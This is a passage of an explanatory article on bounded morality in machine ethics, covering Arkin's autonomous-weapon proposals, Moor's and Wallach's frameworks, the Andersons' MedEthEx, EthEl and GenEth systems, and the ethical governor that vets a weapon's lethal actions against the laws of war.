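# Bounded Morality: Limited Moral Reasoning in Machines and What a Machine Can Understand About Harm

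## What is bounded morality?

Bounded morality is the idea that a machine can keep to moral standards in the situations its designers built it for, but not in general. The definition comes from roboticist Ronald Arkin's *Counterpoint* (2015), one side of a printed debate about banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Arkin opposed an outright ban, but argued that armies should use these weapons only in specialised missions where bounded morality applies. He named three: room clearing (securing a building one room at a time), countersniper operations (finding and stopping a hidden shooter), and perimeter protection in the DMZ (the buffer strip between North and South Korea).

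Under bounded morality, a robot that guards a fence has to meet only the standards that apply to guarding a fence. It does not need to handle questions such as whether people may break a promise to a dying friend or how a family should divide an inheritance. A human guard who understood nothing of such matters would seem badly defective as a person, but the same gap may do no harm in a machine that never has to act outside its job. This reasoning would apply equally to machines that are not weapons, such as a program that advises nurses on one kind of treatment decision.

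### Why a narrow domain should help

The domain of a machine with bounded morality is the set of situations and choices for which it learned its moral rules or its designers wrote them. The philosopher Colin Allen (2010), in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that when a machine works in a relatively closed environment with few options, its designers may be able to anticipate the situations it will face and specify the right action in advance.

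Unlike a rule for a sentry at a fence, the First Law of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction has no limited domain. It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The philosopher James Moor observed in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that robots applying the law thoroughly might have to roam the world looking for harm to prevent. A robot assistant might keep interfering with its owner's plans, since most plans carry some risk.

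People also agree more about the rules within a domain than about ethics in general. Wendell Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, noted that one ethical theory can predominate within a particular field. Wallach suggested that medicine would use a short list of prima facie duties (duties that hold unless a stronger one overrides them) and finance a utilitarian weighing of costs and benefits. War has unusually explicit rules in international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. Arkin's 2009 book therefore treats battlefield ethics as easier to build into a machine than ethics elsewhere. According to Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a synopsis of the book, Arkin starts from two conditions for an attack: the rules of engagement must oblige the machine to make it, and it must not conflict with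 any law of war.

Even once a text is agreed, turning it into a program is difficult. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin listed translating international protocols into a form that machines can use among the "daunting problems" still open in 2010. He proposed using modal logics, which are formal languages that can express what must be so and what may be so.

The last advantage is a known set of actions. A sentry robot might be able to do little more than wait, warn, report and fire, so designers can write a test for each action, which nobody could do for everything a person might do in a day. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, describes a component that relies on this. Their "ethical governor" blocks a lethal action if the action fails a check against stored rules.

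How much bounded morality helps depends on the mission, and Arkin's three examples are not equally convincing. Few people have an innocent reason to be in a closed military strip, but a room in a town may contain a family. The machine must then tell a frightened civilian from a fighter within seconds, and calling the mission "room clearing" makes that no easier. Arkin tried to address this by adding conditions. Such weapons should serve in high-intensity wars between states and not in counterinsurgencies, so that they seldom meet civilians, and they should work alongside soldiers rather than replace them. Commanders have to apply these conditions, so the people who decide where to send the machine make many of the moral judgments before it is deployed.

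Some writers who doubt that machines can be moral in general still accept the argument from narrowness. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) concludes that machines are unlikely to reach full moral competence, but grants that artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity to the particulars of a case matters less. In *Robots and Respect*, Robert Sparrow grants that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually admitted, but defends the intuition that something is wrong with it.

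### Where the idea came from

The phrase "bounded morality" is older than Arkin's definition and comes from machine ethics, the research field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Machine ethics is concerned with what the machines themselves do, whereas older work on computer ethics was about what people do with them. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop used the term "machine ethics" in 1987. Researchers first met to discuss the subject at a 2005 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, where the contributions included a learning model for informed consent, an attempt to mechanise the logic of obligation, and a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions.

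A year after the symposium, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argued in *Why Machine Ethics?* that the field should be taken seriously. They began with driverless trains, which already ran at airports and on some metro lines. On a complicated enough network, a runaway train might one day have to go down one of two tracks with people on both, and the software of the time could not take those people into account. The article also describes how a credit card company's computer refused Allen's card at a petrol station because he had driven almost 2,000 miles without using it. Allen only had to make a phone call, but the harm would be much more serious if an automated medical system denied someone a life-saving operation.

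Allen and colleagues put off the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical. That question usually presumes an agent that acts intentionally and freely, and the three of them could not agree on whether a suitably programmed computer could even have a mind. They could agree on an engineering problem, which was how to get artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents. They had good reason not to wait for the philosophy to be settled, because an autonomous system can hurt people even if it acts in ignorance and is no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire. To minimise harm, a system has to register the possible harmful consequences of its options and choose accordingly.

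Allen and colleagues suggest that an engineer could treat ethics as one more set of constraints on a program. Some would be hard constraints, which the program may never break, and others would be soft constraints, which it may stretch for the sake of other goals. With the right constraints and the right formulas for settling conflicts between them, the result would be "a kind of 'bounded morality'". Such a machine would behave inoffensively as long as every situation it met fitted the general constraints its designers had predicted.

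That is faint praise, and the condition at the end is both a warning and a specification. Arkin, who cites the article for the term, turned the limit into a design goal, which is to choose missions where the condition holds. Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quotes the phrase from one of Arkin's earlier reports, so Arkin had been using it for some years by then.

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) uses the term differently from Arkin, for how any agent, human or artificial, reasons about moral problems with limited time, information and computing power. These limits come from the reasoner's resources, whereas Arkin's come from the job, so "resource-bounded moral reasoning" is a safer label for this sense. Wallach had already used "bounded morality" in the resource sense in 2007, to describe people who use rules of thumb to avoid endless computation.

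### Operational and functional morality

A machine may act as if it were moral because its designers did all the moral thinking beforehand, or because it does some of that thinking itself. Wallach and Allen call the first operational morality and the second functional morality. Wallach explains in *The Conscience Of The Machine* that a machine has operational morality to the extent that its designers can predict every situation it will encounter and build in the response. Once they can no longer predict how it will behave with new inputs, it needs functional morality and must process a range of moral considerations itself when choosing what to do.

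A robot that delivers medicines around a hospital has operational morality if its makers programmed it to stop whenever anything blocks its path. They already decided that avoiding a collision matters more than arriving on time, so the robot has nothing to weigh. Now suppose the robot is carrying an urgent drug, a crowd fills the corridor, and the only other route would put it in the way of a stretcher. If its makers hadn't anticipated this, the robot would need some way to detect that delaying the drug and delaying the stretcher both matter, and to compare them, which would be functional morality, at least in a small way.

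Both terms depend on two dimensions, autonomy (what a device has the power to do) and ethical sensitivity (which morally relevant facts it can take in and use). A hammer, in an example from the magazine Yale Scientific, has neither. A thermostat has a little of each, since it senses temperature and can switch on a furnace. The worrying combination is high autonomy with very little sensitivity. Allen thought in 2010 that machines were heading that way because they were working in more open environments, with more options and less oversight, while few researchers were working on ethical sensitivity.

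Designers lose the ability to predict a machine's behavior for ordinary reasons. Hundreds of engineers may contribute to one machine, with different companies supplying different parts, so no single person fully understands how the whole machine will respond to new inputs.

Allen warned against treating the distinction between operational and functional morality as strict, and bounded morality blurs it. Arkin's sentry looks functional because it would compare each situation with stored rules and act on the result. It also looks operational, because it could do so only if people had already decided what kinds of situation would arise and which rules governed them. Designers must foresee the kinds of case but may leave the individual cases to the machine. Whether they can foresee even the kinds is harder to say, and depends heavily on how orderly the domain is.

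### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

*The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (Moor, 2006) sets out another vocabulary, now standard in the field, that sorts machines by how ethics enters into what they do.

- An **ethical impact agent** is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
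- An **implicit ethical agent** has ethical considerations built into its design but represents no ethical principle. A cash machine gives out the right amount of money and limits daily withdrawals, and no line of its program mentions honesty.
- An **explicit ethical agent** represents ethical principles and uses them to choose, and it can work out a reasonable resolution when they conflict. Everyday examples were lacking when Moor wrote. His suggestion was a system that distributes aid after a hurricane and has to decide whom to help first.
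- A **full ethical agent** makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentions and free will. The ordinary example is an adult human being.

Bounded morality does not require a full ethical agent. A bounded machine could be an implicit agent, if its makers had worked out every response, or an explicit one that applies its principles only within its domain. Moor thought research should aim for explicit agents, because full agents may never exist and implicit ones are "too little" for machines with growing autonomy. He also expected explicit agents to succeed in limited settings first. He thought the most serious objection to this research was that computers lacked common sense, on which ethics depends heavily, and worked best in well-defined domains. For the hurricane system, though, doing well enough in a limited set of situations might be enough, particularly if the human relief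 effort was as poor as the one after Hurricane Katrina.

Moor claims that explicit agents can act *from* ethics, while a cash machine merely acts *according to* it. He answers the objection that a machine without consciousness cannot really be doing ethics by comparing ethics to chess. A chess program is not conscious either, yet it plays well because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. The comparison is persuasive about results but less so about ethics, because many people think a moral agent must care about somebody, and chess has no such requirement.

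### Two questions

The field's founders proposed several standards for judging whether the procedure chooses well inside its domain, and a machine could meet one but fail another. Arkin asks only that a robot do better than human soldiers in the same circumstances, not that it be perfect. Allen and two other colleagues had considered a "moral Turing test", in which a judge reads paired descriptions of what a human and a machine did and tries to pick out the machine, but they saw that matching humans might be too low a standard. Moor preferred to ask the machine for its justifications and compare them with those of good human decision-makers, because people often disagree about the verdicts.

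Wallach argues in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that there is a practical need to keep robots from harming people even if robots can never be true moral decision-makers. That need is reason enough to build procedures for choosing well, but it does not settle whether a machine that applies them correctly has made a moral judgement, or whether the people affected by its choices are entitled to an agent that has made one.

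## How can a machine learn an ethical rule for one kind of decision?

The clearest example of a procedure for choosing well in one domain comes from medicine. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, spent more than a decade writing programs that learn an ethical rule from experts' verdicts on particular cases. The best known, MedEthEx, addresses only whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

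The Andersons first needed an ethical theory definite enough to program. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) wanted one that never contradicts itself, covers every dilemma, is practical to follow and agrees with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They began with hedonistic act utilitarianism because it already resembles arithmetic.

### The utilitarian sum

Hedonistic act utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. Jeremy Bentham, one of its founders, called this "moral arithmetic", and the Andersons wrote it as a formula:

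Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over each person affected

Each effect's score is its intensity, from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant), multiplied by its duration in days and its probability. Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to move a patient who sleeps badly into a ward's only quiet room, which means moving out the patient who has it now. If the nurse swaps them, the bad sleeper will probably be somewhat happier for four days (1 × 4 × 0.8 = 3.2) and the other patient may be very annoyed for one (−2 × 1 × 0.5 = −1), for a total of 2.2. If the patients stay where they are, the bad sleeper may be somewhat unhappy for four days (−1 × 4 × 0.5 = −2) and the other patient will probably have one pleasant day (1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8), for a total of −1.2. The nurse should swap them because that total is higher.

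The team's first program, Jeremy, did this calculation without the duration. It asked the user to estimate roughly how pleasant each action would be for each person and how likely that effect was. The team concluded that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person can, because it makes no arithmetic errors, doesn't favour anyone and can consider every option.

The formula can give troubling answers. Suppose a patient refuses an operation that six relatives want her to have. Forcing it on her might make her very unhappy for ten days (−2 × 10 × 0.8 = −16) and each relative somewhat happy for the same ten days (1 × 10 × 0.8 = 8, or 48 for all six), for a total of 32. If respecting her refusal would instead make her somewhat happy and each relative somewhat unhappy, it scores 8 − 48 = −40, so the formula favours forcing the operation on her. Anderson and colleagues give the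 more familiar example of killing one person to save five. They dropped the theory because most ethicists think it permits violations of individual rights, so it fails the test of agreeing with expert intuition.

They turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who proposed seven prima facie duties: to keep promises, make amends, return favours, treat people justly, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. Because doing good and avoiding harm are separate duties, a theory can treat hurting someone as worse than failing to help. But Ross offered no method for resolving conflicts between duties except consulting one's intuition, which a person can use to rationalise almost anything. MedEthEx was an attempt to supply a method, based on John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which a thinker moves back and forth between verdicts on cases and general principles, adjusting each until they fit.

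### Why medicine?

Medicine already had a shorter list of four duties, from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not doing harm), justice and respect for the patient's autonomy. The team chose medicine because one member had a background in the field, health workers usually have the facts needed to judge how far a duty applies, and an ageing population was making the need for advice more urgent.

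Biomedical ethicists agree more than ethicists in other applied fields, and this is the reason that matters most for the method. The Andersons thought they agree partly because hospitals and ethics boards have had to settle real cases. They also thought medicine had an advantage because its goal, the best possible health of the patient, is ethically defensible in itself. In business or law, the goal may be profit or the interests of a guilty client, and ethics only limits how people pursue it.

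### MedEthEx, step by step

In the dilemma, a competent adult has turned down a recommended treatment. The health worker can accept the decision as final or try again to change the patient's mind, but neither option involves forcing treatment. The choice is difficult because the refusal may not be fully autonomous. A fully autonomous refusal must rest on a sufficient understanding of the situation and be sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as lack of money, and of inner ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear.

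Three of the four duties apply, and the user scores both actions on each:

- **Nonmaleficence** runs from −2 (the action will probably cause severe harm that could have been prevented) to +2 (it will probably prevent severe harm).
- **Beneficence** runs from −2 (the other action would probably have improved the patient's quality of life significantly) to +2 (this action probably will).
- **Respect for autonomy** has only three values here. Trying again scores −1, accepting a refusal that seems less than fully autonomous scores +1, and accepting a fully autonomous one scores +2.

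Three possible levels of harm, three of benefit, and two kinds of refusal make 18 cases. The team gave the program four of them, with the right answers. For those answers, they relied on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who had written a book about making decisions for others, and on the project's own ethicist.

| Why the patient refuses | Try again (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Accept (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Verdict |
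|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing religious beliefs forbid a life-saving antibiotic | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| False rumours about a drug that would only ease some symptoms | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| A patient with incurable cancer is convinced he is free of it, and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Apparent depression leads a patient to refuse safe surgery for a disfiguring growth | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

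The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's. In the antibiotic case, the scores for accepting minus those for trying again are −4 on harm, −4 on benefit and +3 on autonomy. Swapping the two actions also produces a counterexample for each case, so four verdicts yield eight training examples.

If a machine gives each duty a weight and adds up the results, no sensible set of weights will fit the verdicts. With weights *n* for nonmaleficence, *b* for beneficence and *a* for autonomy, the antibiotic verdict requires 3*a* to be greater than 4*n* + 4*b*. The chemotherapy verdict requires 2*n* + 2*b* to be greater than 2*a*, so 4*n* + 4*b* must be greater than 4*a*. Together, the verdicts require 3*a* to be greater than 4*a*, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight.

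The team therefore used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a logical rule covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The search starts from the absurdly general rule that every action is better than every other. It then raises the minimum differences an action must reach until the rule excludes every counterexample. If that also excludes a correct verdict, the program adds another clause to bring the verdict back in. MedEthEx ended up with four clauses, and one action is ethically preferable to another if any of them is true:

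- its autonomy score is higher by at least 3;
- its harm score is lower by no more than 1, its benefit score by no more than 3 and its autonomy score by no more than 1;
- its harm score is higher by at least 1, and its autonomy score is lower by no more than 2;
- its benefit score is higher by at least 3, and its autonomy score is lower by no more than 2.

In ordinary language, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any avoidable harm or a severe loss of benefit.

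The rule can also be applied to a case that was not among the four. A patient is terrified of needles and refuses injections that would probably prevent a dangerous blood clot but would not make her feel any better. Trying again to persuade her scores +2 on harm, 0 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, while accepting her refusal scores −2, 0 and +1. Trying again is therefore ahead by 4 on harm, level on benefit and behind by 2 on autonomy. This satisfies the clause about preventing harm, and no clause favors accepting, so the verdict is to try again. If she had refused on settled religious grounds, accepting would have scored +2 on autonomy, the autonomy difference would have been 3, and the verdict would have been to accept.

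The rule covered all 14 remaining cases, and the Andersons reported that its answers matched the ethicists' consensus. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 16 of the 18 cases can be settled from the four training verdicts by assuming that a stronger reason never counts for less. For example, if it is right to accept a fully autonomous refusal when the patient will probably die, it is surely right in the eight fully autonomous cases where less is at stake. Only two cases, including the patient with the fear of needles, can't be settled this way. Both are refusals that are not fully autonomous and risk some harm or severe harm, but no loss of quality of life. The program sensibly extended its rule to them because no training case contradicted it.

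The Andersons nevertheless thought that nobody had stated this principle explicitly before, and that it supported Ross's view that harming is worse than failing to help. Writing the principle down is useful because a program can then cite it to justify a recommendation. They thought a machine could do this without being morally responsible.

### From adviser to robot

MedEthEx only gave advice. A person answered its questions and decided whether to follow its recommendation. The team preferred to start with an adviser because the public would accept one more easily, users could supply the facts, and the program could leave decisions to the user when experts disagreed.

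EthEl, the next system, acted on its own conclusions. It reminded elderly patients to take their medicine and decided when a refusal was serious enough to report to an overseer, usually a doctor. The Andersons reused MedEthEx's rule, replacing "try again" with "notify the overseer". The doctor entered when the medicine was due, how much harm could follow from missing it, how much good it would do, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur or the good to be lost. The scores changed as the hours passed, until the rule favoured a reminder and later, if the patient ignored the reminders, a notification.

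Both systems depended on a list of duties that people had drawn up in advance. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program that builds the list in conversation with an ethicist. The program starts with no features, and the ethicist enters cases, says which action is better and names what is ethically relevant. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then distinguish them by adding a feature or using a finer scale. One domain was a car that can take over from its driver. An ethicist who approves of intervention against speeding might disapprove when the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital, so "prevention of imminent harm to persons" has to go on the list beside "keeping within the speed limit". GenEth produced a rule with five clauses from six cases in this domain.

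The Andersons then put a learned rule into a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which they believed was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson imagine such a robot's day in an assisted living facility. The robot scores every action it could take, including charging its batteries, ranks them with the rule and takes the top one. When a resident who is talking with someone puts off a medicine that would make him more comfortable, the robot accepts the delay. Later, when waiting longer is likely to cause him pain, it reminds him again, explains why it can't accept another delay and goes to find a nurse. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later reported versions for both a simulated and a physical robot in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*.

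Under the rule GenEth learned for medication reminders, as in MedEthEx, a difference of 1 on harm or 3 on benefit is enough to justify action. But autonomy is now scored only from −1 to +1, so there is no separate value for a fully autonomous refusal. In MedEthEx such a refusal always prevailed, and it decided half of the 18 cases. Under the reminder rule, the robot tells the overseer whenever doing so scores better on harm, even if the resident has thought the matter through. This may be acceptable, since the overseer can still respect the resident's wishes, but it is a substantive moral choice that results from the range of numbers allowed for one duty.

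### How well did the rules match ethicists?

To test GenEth's rules, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They called this an Ethical Turing Test. It sets a higher standard than the moral Turing test described earlier because the machine has to match trained ethicists rather than ordinary people. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

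That figure includes the project's own ethicist, one of the five, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%, with individual rates from 75% to 89%. The program had also learned its rules from about 60% of the test questions. Those questions measured whether the outside ethicists shared the verdicts the program had been given. Only about eleven questions tested how well the rules extended to new cases.

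Refusal of treatment, the dilemma the team had picked in 2006 from a field known for its consensus, was the most contested of the four domains. Anderson and Anderson answer that an autonomous system is less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and that agreement was clearer in the other three domains, which are better suited to machines. That is a fair point, but the disagreement still weakens MedEthEx as evidence that ethicists' agreement can be turned into rules where the stakes are high.

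### Whose verdicts?

People made most of the moral judgments in MedEthEx before the program started. They picked the dilemma, limited it to two actions, set justice aside, defined each point on the scale and supplied the verdicts. After the program has learned its rule, a user has to make further moral judgments to score a real patient. The hardest question in that example is whether the patient's terror of needles makes her refusal less than fully autonomous, and the verdict depends on the answer. The program's interface shows questions to help with the scoring, but these are also based on ethicists' knowledge of the dilemma.

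The consensus was partly an assumption. The team took Buchanan and Brock's discussion as a guide to what bioethicists in general think and described their own ethicist's views as reflecting a general consensus, but they didn't poll bioethicists before training the program.

The Andersons think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists really disagree. GenEth can at least show whether the ethicists disagree about which features a case has, the degree to which it has them, or how much weight they deserve. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a 2020 survey of 48 ethical machines, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues object that holding a machine back is also a moral choice and gives up whatever good the machine would have done. This objection is stronger when the machine is a robot than when it only gives advice. MedEthEx can pass a disputed case to the doctor who is already there,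 but if a short-staffed care home keeps its robot switched off, there may be nobody to notice a missed dose.

Another response to disagreement is to draw on more sources. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues have a robot use cases from several moral theories because there is no agreed one. The Andersons have moved in a similar direction. Their project site, Machine Ethics, lists work since 2020 on bringing public opinion into policy decisions.

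The closest successor to MedEthEx in hospital ethics is METHAD, an advisory program that Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*. They call MedEthEx pioneering, but say it never got beyond an early prototype and covered a dilemma where the law already gives patients with full decisional capacity the right to refuse. The law settles the half of the 18 cases in which the patient is fully autonomous, but not whether to try again in the other half. They also think true-or-false rules are too crude for clinical ethics, where many factors interact.

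METHAD takes 20 facts about a case, such as the patient's age and capacity to decide, and passes them through a network of 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections. It outputs a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour). To find the weights, the program starts with random guesses, keeps those whose answers come closest to the known solutions and combines them into new guesses. Its makers trained it on 69 published cases that had gone before clinical ethics committees, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). These cases are a broader source of verdicts than two philosophers and a colleague, though journals probably favour unusual cases. Like MedEthEx, METHAD leaves out justice.

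Some recent work still uses explicit principles. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) presents its work as following MedEthEx and EthEl, and represents conflicts between principles as weighted arguments. Other researchers now give cases directly to language models without supplying a rule for the dilemma. For *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (2025), Mugu, Carr and colleagues wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, including seven refusals of treatment, and compared three models' answers with the majority view of five physicians. The physicians agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The models, which were already ageing, matched the majority on only 22 to 27 cases at first, and on 38 to 40 after the researchers reworked the prompts.

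The higher figures are hard to interpret because the researchers revised the prompts until they could remove no more disagreements on those same 44 cases. The panel's specialties were emergency medicine, surgery and radiology, and another panel might have led the models to different answers. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, a case-based audit, puts 60 dilemmas to five models, three times each. It measures how closely each model's answers match those of the other models and its own repeated answers, so it doesn't need a panel to supply the right answers.

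## How would a weapon check its actions against the laws of war?

MedEthEx had to find its own rule because ethicists agreed about cases but nobody had written down the principle behind their verdicts. The laws of war are already written down. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises what international humanitarian law requires of every attack. Attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilians, satisfy the rule of proportionality and take feasible precautions beforehand. An engineer has to turn those duties into tests that a computer can run before a weapon fires.

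The best-known attempt is the ethical governor, which Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described in 2009 in work funded by the US Army Research Office. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that people generally credit it as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. This credit is generous because MedEthEx came three years earlier, but MedEthEx only gave advice, while the governor can veto a weapon's actions.

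### Between the controller and the weapon

A robot of this kind already has a controller that chooses its next action, and actuators that move it and release its weapons. The governor sits between the two and checks every lethal action the controller selects before the actuators carry it out. In an interview for Robohub's *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), Arkin called the governor a "bolt on" component. Its name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits.

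Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, express the idea in symbols. If ρ is the lethal response that the controller proposes, and P is the set of lethal responses that are ethical in that situation, the governor's output is:

- ρ, if ρ belongs to P;
- ∅ (no lethal response) or an acceptable alternative, if it does not.

After a veto, the governor reports which rule the proposal broke. The report goes to the human operator and to the robot's planning software, which can look for another way to do the mission.

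Because the governor is a separate component, its designers don't have to know why the controller proposed an attack. But the governor can only react to proposals. Dennis and Fisher contrast systems that veto or rank other components' proposals with proactive ones that suggest a different course of action. If a robot could save some civilians by warning them to leave, the governor could not suggest the warning.

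### A law as a line of logic

The governor stores each rule as a record with seven fields. One of them puts the rule in a class, such as military necessity or proportionality, so that the program can apply the rules in order. The other six look like this in the rule on cultural property:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
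| Full description | Bans attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The descriptions let people read why the governor allowed or stopped an attack. The program tests the logical form, which is true when the robot has identified its target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

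The rule's logical form is stricter than the law it encodes. It bans attacks on anything *near* a church or museum, while the law bans attacks *on* the building itself. A computer can measure the distance to a building on a map much more easily than it can work out what an attack is directed at. A programmer still has to choose what distance counts as near.

The governor stores the laws of war in long-term memory. These laws apply to every mission, and nobody can change them without special "two-key" permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, such as the borders of the "kill zones" outside which the robot may not fire. Either set of rules can prohibit an action, but only the rules of engagement can require one, so the laws of war never require the robot to fire.

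Arkin told Robohub that his team never tried to encode all the laws of war, only those relevant to the narrow situation a robot would be in. For clearing a room, these might be little more than bans on shooting civilians and people who have surrendered.

Operators can override a rule by changing its "active" field. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) summarises a survey from the same project, in which 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The governor gives a robot something like that right, but an operator can withdraw it.

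### The order of the tests

Before the governor can test a proposed action, it has to turn sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements such as "the target is in a kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It writes these statements to a shared memory called a blackboard and recomputes them each time the controller proposes an action.

Three conditions must hold throughout. Someone has authorised lethal force, there is a military need for it, and someone has accepted responsibility, with help from a separate program called the responsibility advisor. The governor then runs four tests:

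1. **Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty?** The perception system gives each object a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a certainty. The certainty must reach a threshold that people set for that class before the mission. If it falls short, the robot may not fire, but it can try to get a better look.
2. **Does any prohibition apply?** One is enough to stop the attack. If a known target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies it as a non-combatant and tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
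3. **Does any obligation apply?** At least one rule of engagement must require the attack. Otherwise the robot holds its fire and continues the mission.
4. **Is there a proportionate way to attack?** The governor searches for a weapon and a release position that keep civilian harm to an acceptable level. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.

The test for an obligation is stricter than what most soldiers face. A soldier can often choose whether to shoot at a lawful target, but this robot cannot, and fires only when a rule requires it to. How much restraint this adds depends on how broadly commanders write the rules. For example, one of the simulations includes the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged", which covers many attacks.

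Arkin had proposed modal logics for ethical rules, but the prototype used a simpler logic of true-or-false statements joined by words such as AND. Arkin and colleagues thought this was enough for war because the law and the rules of engagement are fairly clear about what they require and forbid. They expected health care to need deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission.

### How the governor handles proportionality

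Proportionality is harder to program, because the law does not say how many civilian deaths a destroyed tank is worth. The 2009 prototype used two tables. One listed what each weapon would do, in this case to a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to non-combatants | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
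| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The other showed how much collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property) the governor would allow for targets of different importance. A person rates military necessity from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage accepted (none, low, medium or high) |
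|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan call the values in both tables hypothetical, so the tables aren't a proposal for real missions, but their structure still matters. Levels 3 and 4 have the same limit, and level 5 has no limit because "high" is the top grade. A target with the top score can therefore never fail this part of the test, however many civilians are nearby, and only a specific prohibition could protect those civilians.

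The search starts with the most effective weapon. For each release position from which that weapon would neutralise the target, the governor checks the prohibitions again and estimates the "carnage", which combines structural damage with civilian, enemy and friendly casualties. It keeps the position with the least carnage. If that amount is allowed by the table, the robot may fire. If not, the governor tries the next most effective weapon, and if none is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

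The designers wanted this search to follow the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to try to reduce the number of civilians who die, as well as not intending to kill them. The program looks for ways to reduce civilian deaths with one weapon at a time, starting with the most effective. It stops as soon as it finds an acceptable position for that weapon, so the governor never checks whether a smaller weapon would have harmed nobody.

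### A funeral and a convoy

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. A simulated drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs over an area with two kill zones. It could attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, all with a military necessity of 2. The controller proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, so the governor had attacks to block.

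In one scenario, which Arkin and colleagues modelled loosely on a real event, a group of enemy soldiers is attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack. The governor has evidence that the target is in the kill zone, that the robot has identified it, that it is a group of soldiers, and that it is near a cultural landmark, which here is the cemetery. The landmark triggers the rule on cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.

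Most people would probably approve of blocking the attack, but perhaps because they think about the mourners or feel that nobody should bomb a burial. The governor has no concept of a funeral. If the same soldiers had buried their comrade in an open field, the cultural rule would not have applied, and the governor would have moved on to the next test.

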